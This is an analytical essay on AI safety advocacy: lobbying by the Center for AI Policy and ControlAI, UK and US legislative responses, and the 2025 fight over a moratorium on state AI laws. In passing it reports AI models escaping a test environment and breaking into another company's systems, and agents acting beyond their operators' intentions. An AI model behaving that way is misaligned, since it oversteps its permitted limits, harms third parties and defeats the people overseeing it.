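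In two years the Center for AI Policy's staff held at least 406 meetings with congressional staffers. Green-Lowe found that Republican staffers, even in 2025, were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were mostly waiting for the Trump administration's position. Congressional offices accepted the group's edits to three draft bills, including ones that widened a safety office's powers and made safety officials financially independent. The group endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It also endorsed two candidates for Congress who promised to make AI safety a priority. One of them, the Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, in language that echoed the group's questionnaire for candidates.

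That is one edited bill for every 135 meetings. This may be good for a new organisation, but other groups have not published comparable figures, and an edit to a draft only matters if the bill passes. A former staff member who reviewed the group's work wrote that "we don't really know" whether it had an impact.

Part of the difficulty is that the group was preparing for a crisis that had not happened yet. Green-Lowe described the strategy as getting legislation ready, telling people about it, and waiting until a crisis made Congress want it. He was not especially hopeful that Congress would act sooner. In July 2026, about a year after the Center for AI Policy closed, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

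### Why it closed

The group closed because it ran out of money, and people have offered several explanations for that.

The organization's management was partly to blame. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, even though they had presumably all joined because they feared extinction, and two founding members left early.

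A second explanation is that funders hold advocacy to a very high standard. A bad lobbyist might entrench a flawed law or turn AI into a partisan issue, while a bad research paper usually wastes only the money spent on it. Some funders also worry that a weak group takes up time that staffers would otherwise give to a better one. The former staff member found this less persuasive than the worry about damage, since a politician who enjoys one event on AI safety may be more willing to attend the next.

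The third is a bias towards research. The former staff member estimates that the main funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and they like results they can see at once. Direct lobbying gets perhaps 2.5% of the money spent on AI safety, though this estimate is very rough, with a 90% range of 1% to 15%. American tax law adds to the problem, because donors cannot deduct gifts to organisations that mainly lobby, and many foundations cannot make such gifts.

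Outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation contributed. The former staff member at first thought that funders simply opposed advocacy, but gave more weight to the group's own mistakes after talking to people who knew how the decisions were made. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA considers the group's strategy sound and its numbers impressive, and does not know why funders turned it down. One funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed the group more than once and also supports other lobbying groups, so not all funders shared the bias against advocacy. A commenter on the former staff member's account suspected that most large grantmakers avoid advocacy about existential risk in particular, in which case the group lost donors by being open about that risk.

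None of these explanations involves legislators refusing to listen, so the group's closure is weak evidence that politicians react badly to talk of extinction. The 406 meetings are some evidence that they don't.

### Passing as a mainstream think tank

Green-Lowe had noticed that some organisations concerned with catastrophic risk try to look like ordinary think tanks with broad interests. He thought this would fail whether or not politicians believed it. If they took the group for a mainstream national security think tank, they would have no particular reason to call it in an AI emergency, because Washington has thousands of policy professionals and most have better connections or credentials. If they saw through the pretence, they would conclude that the group misrepresents itself and does so badly. He added that anyone who explains the dangers of AI clearly enough to persuade a politician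 also reveals what they work on.

This is a good argument for a group that hopes legislators will call it in an emergency. It is less convincing for one that wants only a whistleblower clause, since its staff gain little if a senator remembers them as the people who talked about extinction. It also does not apply to organisations that cover many AI issues because they care about many of them. If the aide ran such a group, she would have nothing to conceal. Openness has also become riskier since Green-Lowe wrote, because Trump administration officials now attack effective altruism by name.

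### How ControlAI recruits legislators

ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. It had between 9 and 15 employees during 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on the British Parliament. They started with no contacts there and sent unsolicited meeting requests to every member. A legislator who agrees to meet gets a personal briefing about extinction risk, "without mincing words" (ControlAI, 2026), and about what governments could do. The adviser then asks the legislator to sign a public statement. Larger requests follow, first to speak publicly about the risk and then to support an amendment or a bill. ControlAI reports that many legislators had never heard of the risk before the meeting.

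ControlAI's theory is the opposite of the plan Samin criticised. It expects that an effective ban would need money, diplomatic effort and years of attention, and that governments will not commit these unless they are truly convinced of the extinction risk. On this view, it is no use persuading a minister to support a ban for some other reason.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the fullest count of results. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on the draft, so the figures come from a sympathetic source. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

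About 48.5% of the legislators who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so the other 47 or so must have come from people who signed by email or before the briefing began. This estimate is rough because some legislators may have had more than one meeting, but it suggests that over a third of the supporters did not need persuading in person. Few of them signed because of ControlAI's mailing list. Its British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with only 5 to 10 signatures.

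The same analysis compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. That ranking depends on counting peers and members of devolved legislatures. The table counts only MPs and covers the three campaigns in the comparison that reported MPs' signatures most clearly.

| Campaign | Demand | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
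| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on leaving the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

On this count ControlAI is level with Zero Hour and well behind the other two. It still did well for its size. The other campaigns dealt with subjects that MPs already knew, and all of them are well-known successes, so the standard is high. The People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament and got about 200,000 members of the public to write to their MPs. The MPs signed a parliamentary motion, which is easy for them to do, but the Big Ask also ended in a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008.

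ControlAI's contacts are mostly backbench MPs and peers. British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Backbenchers can ask questions and table amendments, but the government decides which bills get parliamentary time.

The campaign has also attracted at least one experienced politician, Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords. She was leading it in Westminster by July 2026, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). Naming extinction evidently did not put her off, but one recruit does not show how many others it deters.

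### What a signature shows

The British statement first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called for the world to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction from AI. It then says that specialised AI benefits growth, innovation and public services, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it asks the government to introduce the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful AI systems.

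The aide could sign the whole statement. Its sentence about extinction accurately reports what other people have said. She thinks AI is powerful, so she could accept the warning about security, and she would like the government to regulate AI. The statement includes no call for a ban or a pause, and signatories don't have to say how likely extinction is. On the scale of belief that CeSIA's head uses, a signature is evidence of Level 0, which is knowing that serious people see a big problem. ControlAI accurately describes its supporters as a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat, which is a weaker claim than saying that 125 legislators expect AI to endanger humanity.

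Some of the signatories clearly do believe that AI poses an extinction risk. Des Browne, a former defence secretary on the list in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, argues this at length in his own commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. Browne (2026) calls superintelligence a technology that "could extinguish humanity" and compares the danger with that of nuclear weapons. The list also includes Baroness Kidron, better known for her work on children's safety online. She may share Browne's view, but her signature alone doesn't show that she does.

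Samin's test of how much effort a politician will spend on helping is more informative here. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored it. In September Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). A ban goes much further than the original statement. If all of these supporters had come from the 93 Westminster signatories, three-quarters of that group would have moved from regulation to a ban within months. The real share is likely lower because some supporters were probably new, but this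 is the best sign so far that politicians signed the statement out of more than politeness.

Even so, the bill, which ControlAI drafted, frames the danger as a threat to national security rather than as extinction. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes its definition of artificial superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. This definition suits lawyers better than a probability of human extinction would, and an MP with milder concerns could vote for it. But a developer may not know whether a system meets the definition until it exists, so the bill relies heavily on its powers to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to such a system.

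### Canada and the United States

By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works, along with more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. Its Canadian campaign had a single employee, Samuel Buteau, who met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Members of several Canadian parties signed a statement that goes well beyond the British one. According to the summary in AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, the signatories put the extinction risk from superintelligence on a par with nuclear war and ask Canada to negotiate an international prohibition. The aide could not honestly sign that statement, so the Canadian signatures are better evidence of belief than the British ones. They also show that a blunter text can win support from members of more than one party.

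The campaign helped bring about a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where ControlAI's staff testified alongside several researchers who fear extinction. Their testimony also covered other subjects. When a member of the ethics committee asked the AI researcher David Krueger how government could match the companies' technical competence, he talked about holding companies accountable, transparency and access for independent experts, according to the transcript at openparliament.ca. He wanted those experts to find out, among other things, whether a company had trained a model in ways that cause addiction. The aide would support all of these measures, so a legislator could leave such a hearing with a list of things to do without having formed a view about extinction.

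In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group has shared a draft bill with offices of both parties. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban. Mynet's Turkish report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* said that ControlAI advised on the bill and that a Republican Congress was unlikely to pass it.

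Members of Congress are talking about the subject more. In July 2026 the head of CeSIA reported, using a tracker kept by the lobbying group AI Policy Network, that 40 current members had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work). That is about 7% of Congress, up from a handful of members in early 2023.

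The same essay also gives a doubling time of 5.5 months, which cannot describe the whole period. Growing from five members to 40 takes three doublings, or about one every 14 months over roughly 41 months. The faster rate may fit a recent part of that period.

Legislators who talk about AGI do not necessarily fear it. *What Washington Says About AGI* counted roughly 20 members of Congress who take the prospect seriously. Two of the Republicans among them, Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, worry only about losing a race to China. Samin feared this reaction when he wrote that warnings can make a technology attractive. Chris Murphy, a Democrat, is more concerned with lost jobs and the effect on people's spiritual lives. CeSIA's head puts only about three members at Level 3, meaning they will push for safety even if it hurts them politically.

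Others still seem undecided. In Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda asks a witness whether a state that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. At a private gathering described in an article republished by the Office of Rep. Min, the Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". One of the experts there told him, "I don't think it's going to kill us". An advocate who could not explain why other experts disagree would have been little use to Crane. The aide could learn that explanation, but she would have to present it as other people's opinion.

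### Whether it has changed a law or a vote

ControlAI plainly contributed to two debates in the House of Lords, the Canadian hearings, Sobel's amendment and his bill, but none of these is a law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* noted that private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely pass. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support. The government told the 70 parliamentarians that a ban was not the right approach. It also rejected an emergency "kill switch", arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

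The government has nonetheless moved a long way since the summer, and it mostly cites events to explain why. On 7 September Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament about AI agents that had done things their operators never intended. His statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), cites incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. On 30 November Burnham warned that AI was nearing the point where it could improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he based this on conversations with the institute and the leaders of AI companies. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) likewise links Washington's growing interest in loss of control to the summer's cyber incidents.

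The briefings still achieved something. The head of CeSIA argues that an accident leads to regulation only where people already know what it means and have something to propose. Britain meets those conditions fairly well. Sobel's shutdown amendment came four months before the Hugging Face disclosure, and ControlAI had a draft bill for him to introduce in September. The Center for AI Policy had also prepared for such a moment but was no longer operating when it came. In Britain, however, ministers rejected both measures that ControlAI's supporters proposed, so ControlAI's preparation has so far affected what Parliament discusses more than what the government does.

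A recorded vote on an AI measure that party leaders oppose would be a better test, because anyone could compare how signatories and other MPs in the same party voted. The comparison would be imperfect, since signatories may have been more worried to begin with, but it would show whether they were more likely to defy their leaders.

Meanwhile, the government tabled its own amendment to the same cybersecurity bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the amendment would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In November a Commons committee went further and proposed a regulator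 with the power to pause high-risk training, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

The October amendment resembles the kind of law Samin warned about in 2023. Ministers want it because of cyber incidents, and a company might satisfy them by keeping its agents inside their test environments while it trains something more dangerous. The amendment also resembles what his critics hoped for, because officials could later use their broad inspection powers to look for signs of loss of control. Much will depend on the detailed regulations, which the government will write after consulting the industry. The number of ControlAI's signatories who press for those regulations to cover loss of control will be better evidence of their beliefs than the signatures are.

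## The 2025 fight over state AI laws: one demand, many motives

The Center for AI Policy and ControlAI told politicians why they feared advanced AI and hoped to persuade them. In the summer of 2025, a much larger group of campaigners asked US senators to vote against a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, and did not mind why senators did so. Republican leaders wanted the ban, usually called the moratorium, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from President Trump's tax and spending bill.

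In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The House passed a version in May 2025. In the Senate, a budget bill needs only a simple majority, but everything in it must affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband grants. A state that took any of this money could lose its share of a $42.5 billion fund if it kept enforcing its AI laws.

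The 99 votes to remove the moratorium exaggerate the opposition to it. Campaigners expected every Democrat to vote against it, so they needed four Republicans. A few days before the vote, Obsolete counted three who had reportedly signed a letter against it and two more who had expressed concerns. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, even Cruz voted to remove it. Neil Chilson, one of its loudest supporters, later described the lopsided result as a way to save face. The important question is therefore how the campaigners got the votes of the first few Republicans.

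### Who opposed it, and why

Conservatives did much of that work. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes weeks of pressure from Republican governors, state legislators and think tanks. The activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and asked viewers to phone their senators about an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". He also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. Many of these conservatives distrusted the companies because they thought social media firms had stifled speech during the pandemic. Others wanted to protect states' power to make their own laws.

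State officials had an obvious interest in keeping that power. The law blog Inside Privacy lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on chatbots and social media, and Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* announced a petition supporting those laws. Musicians had a stake in Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from imitations of their voices.

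Some other motives were further from the work of AI safety groups. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects statements from a dockworkers' union worried about automation in ports, a road-safety group that wanted states to regulate self-driving cars, and the media ministry of the United Church of Christ.

Hardly any prominent figures talked about losing control of AI. The clearest exception was Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican, who refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. But most of her argument was about states' rights.

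### What the safety groups contributed

AP's account names no AI safety groups, but the groups' own announcements show that some of them did a lot and mostly talked about other people's concerns.

The Future of Life Institute lobbied against the moratorium. Its chief lobbyist, Jason Van Beek, had worked on the first successful Senate campaign of John Thune, now the majority leader, and then spent two decades as a senior Senate aide. Despite that experience, he had doubted that the moratorium could survive the Senate's budget rules and was shocked when it did.

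Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and two consumer and technology watchdogs gathered 25,000 signatures in two weeks on a petition against preemption, which means federal law overriding state law. In MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, warned of damage to transparency requirements, rules for young people online and protections for artists, but did not mention catastrophic risk.

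Encode, a youth advocacy group, and three partners led 140 children's safety organisations in signing a letter against the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose vote became crucial, shared it publicly. The letter was about children, but its examples of threatened state laws included whistleblower protections, which AI safety groups also want.

Individual believers helped too. In May, *[urgent] Americans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers to call their senators. One commenter recommended leaving out budget procedure and raising concerns about the plan's substance, which might appeal even to conservatives who cared about states' rights.

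Demand Progress, a progressive group that works on corporate power and civil liberties, ran the broadest campaign. It led a coalition of more than 140 organisations and says its campaigns got over 100,000 people to contact Congress (Demand Progress, 2025). Encode worked with Demand Progress to track senators' votes. The same person can appear several times in petitions like these, so adding the totals together would be a mistake.

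The safety groups' share of the organising depends on which organisations count as safety groups. The Future of Life Institute clearly does. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation are debatable because they work on everyday harms as well as on the most advanced systems. If they count, safety groups did a significant part of the organising. Excluding them leaves one experienced lobbyist, some phone calls and the protest group PauseAI, whose contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's, according to Leicht in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. Either way, the safety groups probably could not have moved four Republican senators alone, and nobody has shown whether the conservatives could have done so without them.

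### The compromise that lasted a day

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a new text that shortened the moratorium from ten years to five. It also exempted some kinds of state law, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. In a statement reported by PYMNTS, Blackburn said she was pleased that it exempted laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

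*Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, a release from Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, gives a long list of state laws in danger. The list includes laws on robocalls, rent-setting software and election deepfakes, but none on catastrophic risk. According to the release, the amendment would have blocked state laws that directly regulate AI models. That description fits New York's RAISE Act, which both chambers of the state legislature had passed that June and which would require developers of powerful models to test them and assess their risks, yet the act is not on the list. Even a leading opponent of the deal apparently saw little use in arguing from catastrophic risk.

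The text did exempt common law, the rules courts have built up case by case, so someone harmed by an AI system could probably still have sued for negligence. Lawsuits can help somewhat after a fraud or an injury, but not after human extinction. The shorter term also made little difference to anyone who expected dangerous systems before 2030.

New York might have kept its law by refusing the broadband funds. Obsolete calculated that they equaled 0.3% of New York's state budget, compared with 22% of Montana's. Cantwell thought the Commerce secretary could force states to accept the funds, which would have removed that option. If she was wrong, the moratorium would have bound mainly poorer and more rural states.

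The deal is a real example of the bargain in which the congressional aide accepts audits and gives up a limit on training. If she cared most about protecting children, she could have supported the Blackburn-Cruz text in good conscience, but a colleague who feared extinction would have lost almost everything they wanted.

Blackburn was a good candidate for a separate deal. Her concerns could be met with a short list of exemptions, and state laws against abuse imagery cost AI companies much less than rules on how they develop models. Opponents also needed her because they had so few Republicans. An offer to the dockworkers' union would not have changed a Senate vote, and it would have been harder to write because the union objected to automation in general.

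The text still failed to make the exemptions work, because it protected a listed law only if the law dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock (2025) published an analysis, *The AI Moratorium*, for the Institute for Law & AI the same evening. They pointed out that the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI systems, so AI companies bear nearly all of its burden. A court could easily call that disproportionate, and the law would lose its exemption. They thought this was the most likely reading, and expected companies to sue even if other readings were possible. Laws written specifically to deal with AI were therefore the least likely to qualify.

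The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the text as a clarification that added a few named examples to a broad exemption for general laws. That may well be what the drafters intended, but it did little to reassure a senator who wanted to be sure her own state's law would survive.

On Monday more than 130 organisations attacked the clause in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Washington director of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that the letter appeared to have prompted Blackburn's change of mind. Bannon's allies gave his show much of the credit. Cruz would not remove the words about burden, so Blackburn withdrew her support and joined Cantwell that night in proposing to strike the whole moratorium. Their proposal had passed by morning.

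If the letter did change Blackburn's mind, it is the best evidence that groups close to AI safety affected the result, although publishing a letter does not prove who drafted it. The letter would have worked because it told her she was about to lose something she already wanted, without asking her to care about anything new.

Blackburn left the deal for the same reason she had entered it. If Cruz had deleted one phrase, Blackburn might have stayed, and the Senate might have passed a five-year moratorium that covered laws on catastrophic risk. She also said that Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens until it passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework.

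The advocacy groups were harder to win over with exemptions than Senator Blackburn was. Weeks earlier, in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), the members of the main coalition had told the Senate that "no version of this AI moratorium" was acceptable. A child-safety group that had signed the letter could not later welcome an exemption for children without contradicting it. Blackburn had made no such promise. A coalition that expects its members to receive separate offers can do the same by agreeing beforehand on what they will refuse.

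### Whether the coalition held

Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), this time hoping to put the ban into the annual defence bill. Trump endorsed the policy. Demand Progress convened more than 250 organisations against it, including Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Friends of the Earth. The ban did not become law. Instead, on 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

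So the coalition held against a general ban and apparently grew. The ban's breadth made this easier. TechNet, an industry association, had earlier suggested freezing only state laws on the development of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Songwriters, dockworkers and child-safety campaigners would have had little reason to fight that proposal. The industry and its allies instead pushed for a ban that threatened laws each of these groups cared about, which gave them all a reason to sign the same letter.

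The 2026 proposals were more selective. The table draws on AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) for the first proposal and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) for the second. Details of the last two come from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

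| Proposal | What states would lose | Whose concerns it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | AI laws that the White House considers too burdensome | Parents, people worried about electricity bills, creators, opponents of censorship |
| Great American AI Act, a House draft, June | Laws on how companies build AI, for three years | People worried about catastrophic risk, through federal rules; states could still regulate how people use AI |
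| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports | People worried about risks from the largest models; parents, because states keep protections for minors |
| Planned revision of the FRONTIER Act, November | Only laws weaker than the federal one | The same people, plus those worried about AI systems that help build their successors |

Like the Blackburn-Cruz deal, the March framework addressed the concerns politicians had heard most about and left out catastrophic risk. Chilson described it to AP as an attempt to build "a larger tent".

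The June draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, by contrast centred on catastrophic risk, a concern that almost nobody had voiced in the Senate fight. It defined such a risk as a foreseeable danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or harmful autonomous action by a model without meaningful human oversight. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans and let independent auditors check every six months whether they were following the plans. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

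AI safety groups would have given up state laws on the same subject in exchange for these rules, and both the rules and the freeze would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. One safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats also attacked it. These critics could all oppose the draft without agreeing on what should replace it.

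The draft nominally left child safety and consumer protection to the states, so the people who cared most about those subjects could have let it pass. Many did not believe the exemptions would work. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), warned that the industry would "weaponize" the freeze in court. Blackburn had run into much the same problem a year earlier. Distrust of the drafting may have kept this coalition together as much as loyalty among its members did, and a better-drafted bill would put more strain on it.

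Some people were also willing to give Blackburn the Kids Online Safety Act, one of the laws she had asked for before any preemption. In June 2026 the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Coalition Warns KOSA and ASAA Would Endanger Privacy and Enable Censorship* (2026) objected to efforts to tie a federal AI proposal to that act.

A bill from Utah shows how preemption could divide the coalition. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, wanted large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. They would also have had to publish child-protection plans if minors were likely to use their popular chatbots. The White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate in 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, Utah could probably have kept the child-protection requirement but not those on safety plans and incident reports. Combining child protection with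 the other safety rules did not stop Fiefia from beating a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June, by 69.5% to 30.5%.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Trahan now proposes what she calls floor preemption, which would keep any state law that protects people more than the federal one. The coalition should find this much easier to support together, because nobody in it would have to give up a stronger state law. It also gives the industry much less of what it wanted. Obernolte has not signed on, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Trump could veto the resulting bill, and the Democrats' roughly 259 House seats are well short of the 290 votes needed to override him.

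Some opponents of broad preemption would still split AI regulation between the states and the federal government. On 1 December Fiefia argued that states should handle child safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Most of the 2025 coalition could accept that split. AI safety groups would then depend on Congress alone, although Fiefia plans to reintroduce his state bill.

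States that keep the power to pass AI laws can also use it to weaken them. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its main AI law with a weaker one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes preemption, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

### Encode and the case for narrow groups

Encode's first concern was algorithmic bias rather than extinction. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, to campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments, often produced by algorithms. She feared that the algorithms would be biased against black defendants. By 2024 Encode was one of the sponsors of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest AI developers to guard against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it.

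That may be a case of message drift towards existential risk, the reverse of what AI safety groups usually fear. People who joined over biased software may have come to worry about more powerful systems as those systems appeared, or Encode may have been responding to funders or potential allies, who had more interest in advanced AI by 2024. Its public record fits either explanation. "Broadening" may be a fairer word than "drift", because Encode kept up its earlier kind of work and has also campaigned for laws against child sexual abuse material. A member who signed up to fight biased bail decisions could still reasonably ask when the group's priorities had changed.

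Encode's history slightly supports the aide's position on whom to recruit. A belief requirement in 2020 might have excluded the people who were sponsoring a catastrophic-risk bill four years later. But Encode is only one group, and its history doesn't show how many others never made the same shift.

Leicht calls Encode a great example of the kind of organisation AI safety needs. He wants a variety of groups, each speaking for one constituency, such as young people, workers or artists, and opposes building one broad popular movement. The moratorium is central to his case. He thinks senators listened in 2025 because they believed the opposition was genuine, and that they would have given it less weight if the moratorium's supporters could have shown that safety funders had organised it.

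He thinks a narrow group can credibly claim to know what its members want. His example is Encode, which pairs a youth brand with laws on abuse imagery. He expects such groups to resist capture because their subject is small and stable. If one embarrasses itself, the damage should not spread to safety organisations, because outsiders do not see the group as part of AI safety. Safety organisations could still count on its political support from one fight to the next.

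Encode fits the first part of this argument better than the second. It brought 140 children's organisations to a senator who cared about children, which few groups known mainly for warning about extinction could have done. But its priorities have not stayed small and stable. Leicht also warns that Trump administration officials watch where safety funders send their money. If those funders paid for a dozen groups representing parents, artists and workers, a journalist could link the groups through their funding as easily as Politico linked the AI fellows, and the groups would lose the authenticity Leicht values.

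The Blackburn-Cruz deal shows another weakness of Leicht's narrow groups, which is that they would be especially easy to satisfy one at a time. A group that speaks only for parents can in good faith accept an exemption for children and stop fighting, and one that speaks only for artists can do the same after winning protection for their voices. Encode was less likely to drop out in 2025 because it had already campaigned for the kind of law that the exemptions did not cover.

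## A joint statement by civil-society groups that named no risk

AI safety groups mostly talked about other people's concerns in the fight over state AI laws because they needed those people's votes. About ten civil-society organisations went further in a joint submission to an international consultation and named no concern. Most of them had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross.

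In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the head of CeSIA, describes a joint submission by civil-society groups. It repeatedly used the phrase "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" but named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. Segerie had announced the call for AI red lines in September 2025 with the backing of more than 200 former heads of state, diplomats, Nobel laureates and AI leaders, according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025).

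The drafters wanted the statement to get them a hearing, and they feared that a senior official who disagreed with one named risk would dismiss the whole letter before reading the rest. The group invited CeSIA to co-sign, and Segerie wavered for two weeks while pressing the others to name the risks. CeSIA declined and sent its own submission, which named them. Segerie still calls the drafters thoughtful people who made a defensible bet about a particular audience.

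This is one participant's account, and he names neither the consultation nor the other organisations, so outsiders can't check his description against the text or ask the drafters for their version. That they privately take catastrophic risk seriously is also his judgement. It is plausible, since most of them had signed the red-lines call, which warns that people may find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control of AI.

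### Believers who softened their own words

If Segerie is right about what the drafters believed, all ten organisations could have required their advocates to believe in existential risk and still written the same statement. The congressional aide might even have made the statement more specific, because few officials would think less of her for mentioning jobs or child safety.

CeSIA had also softened its own message by removing the page about risks from its website. Segerie regrets that decision, and also that the red-lines campaign cut a detailed explanation of the risks from its FAQ.

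One reader of Segerie's essay looked at CeSIA's website and imagined a policymaker's aide doing the same after a worrying meeting with another safety group. The aide would find nothing about extinction and conclude that the other group was crazy, since CeSIA would surely have mentioned such a danger if it were real. Segerie replied that 99% of CeSIA's impact comes from its other work, that the website is mostly there to open doors, and that the material on extinction would go back at some point. He had rejected much the same reasoning for the joint submission.

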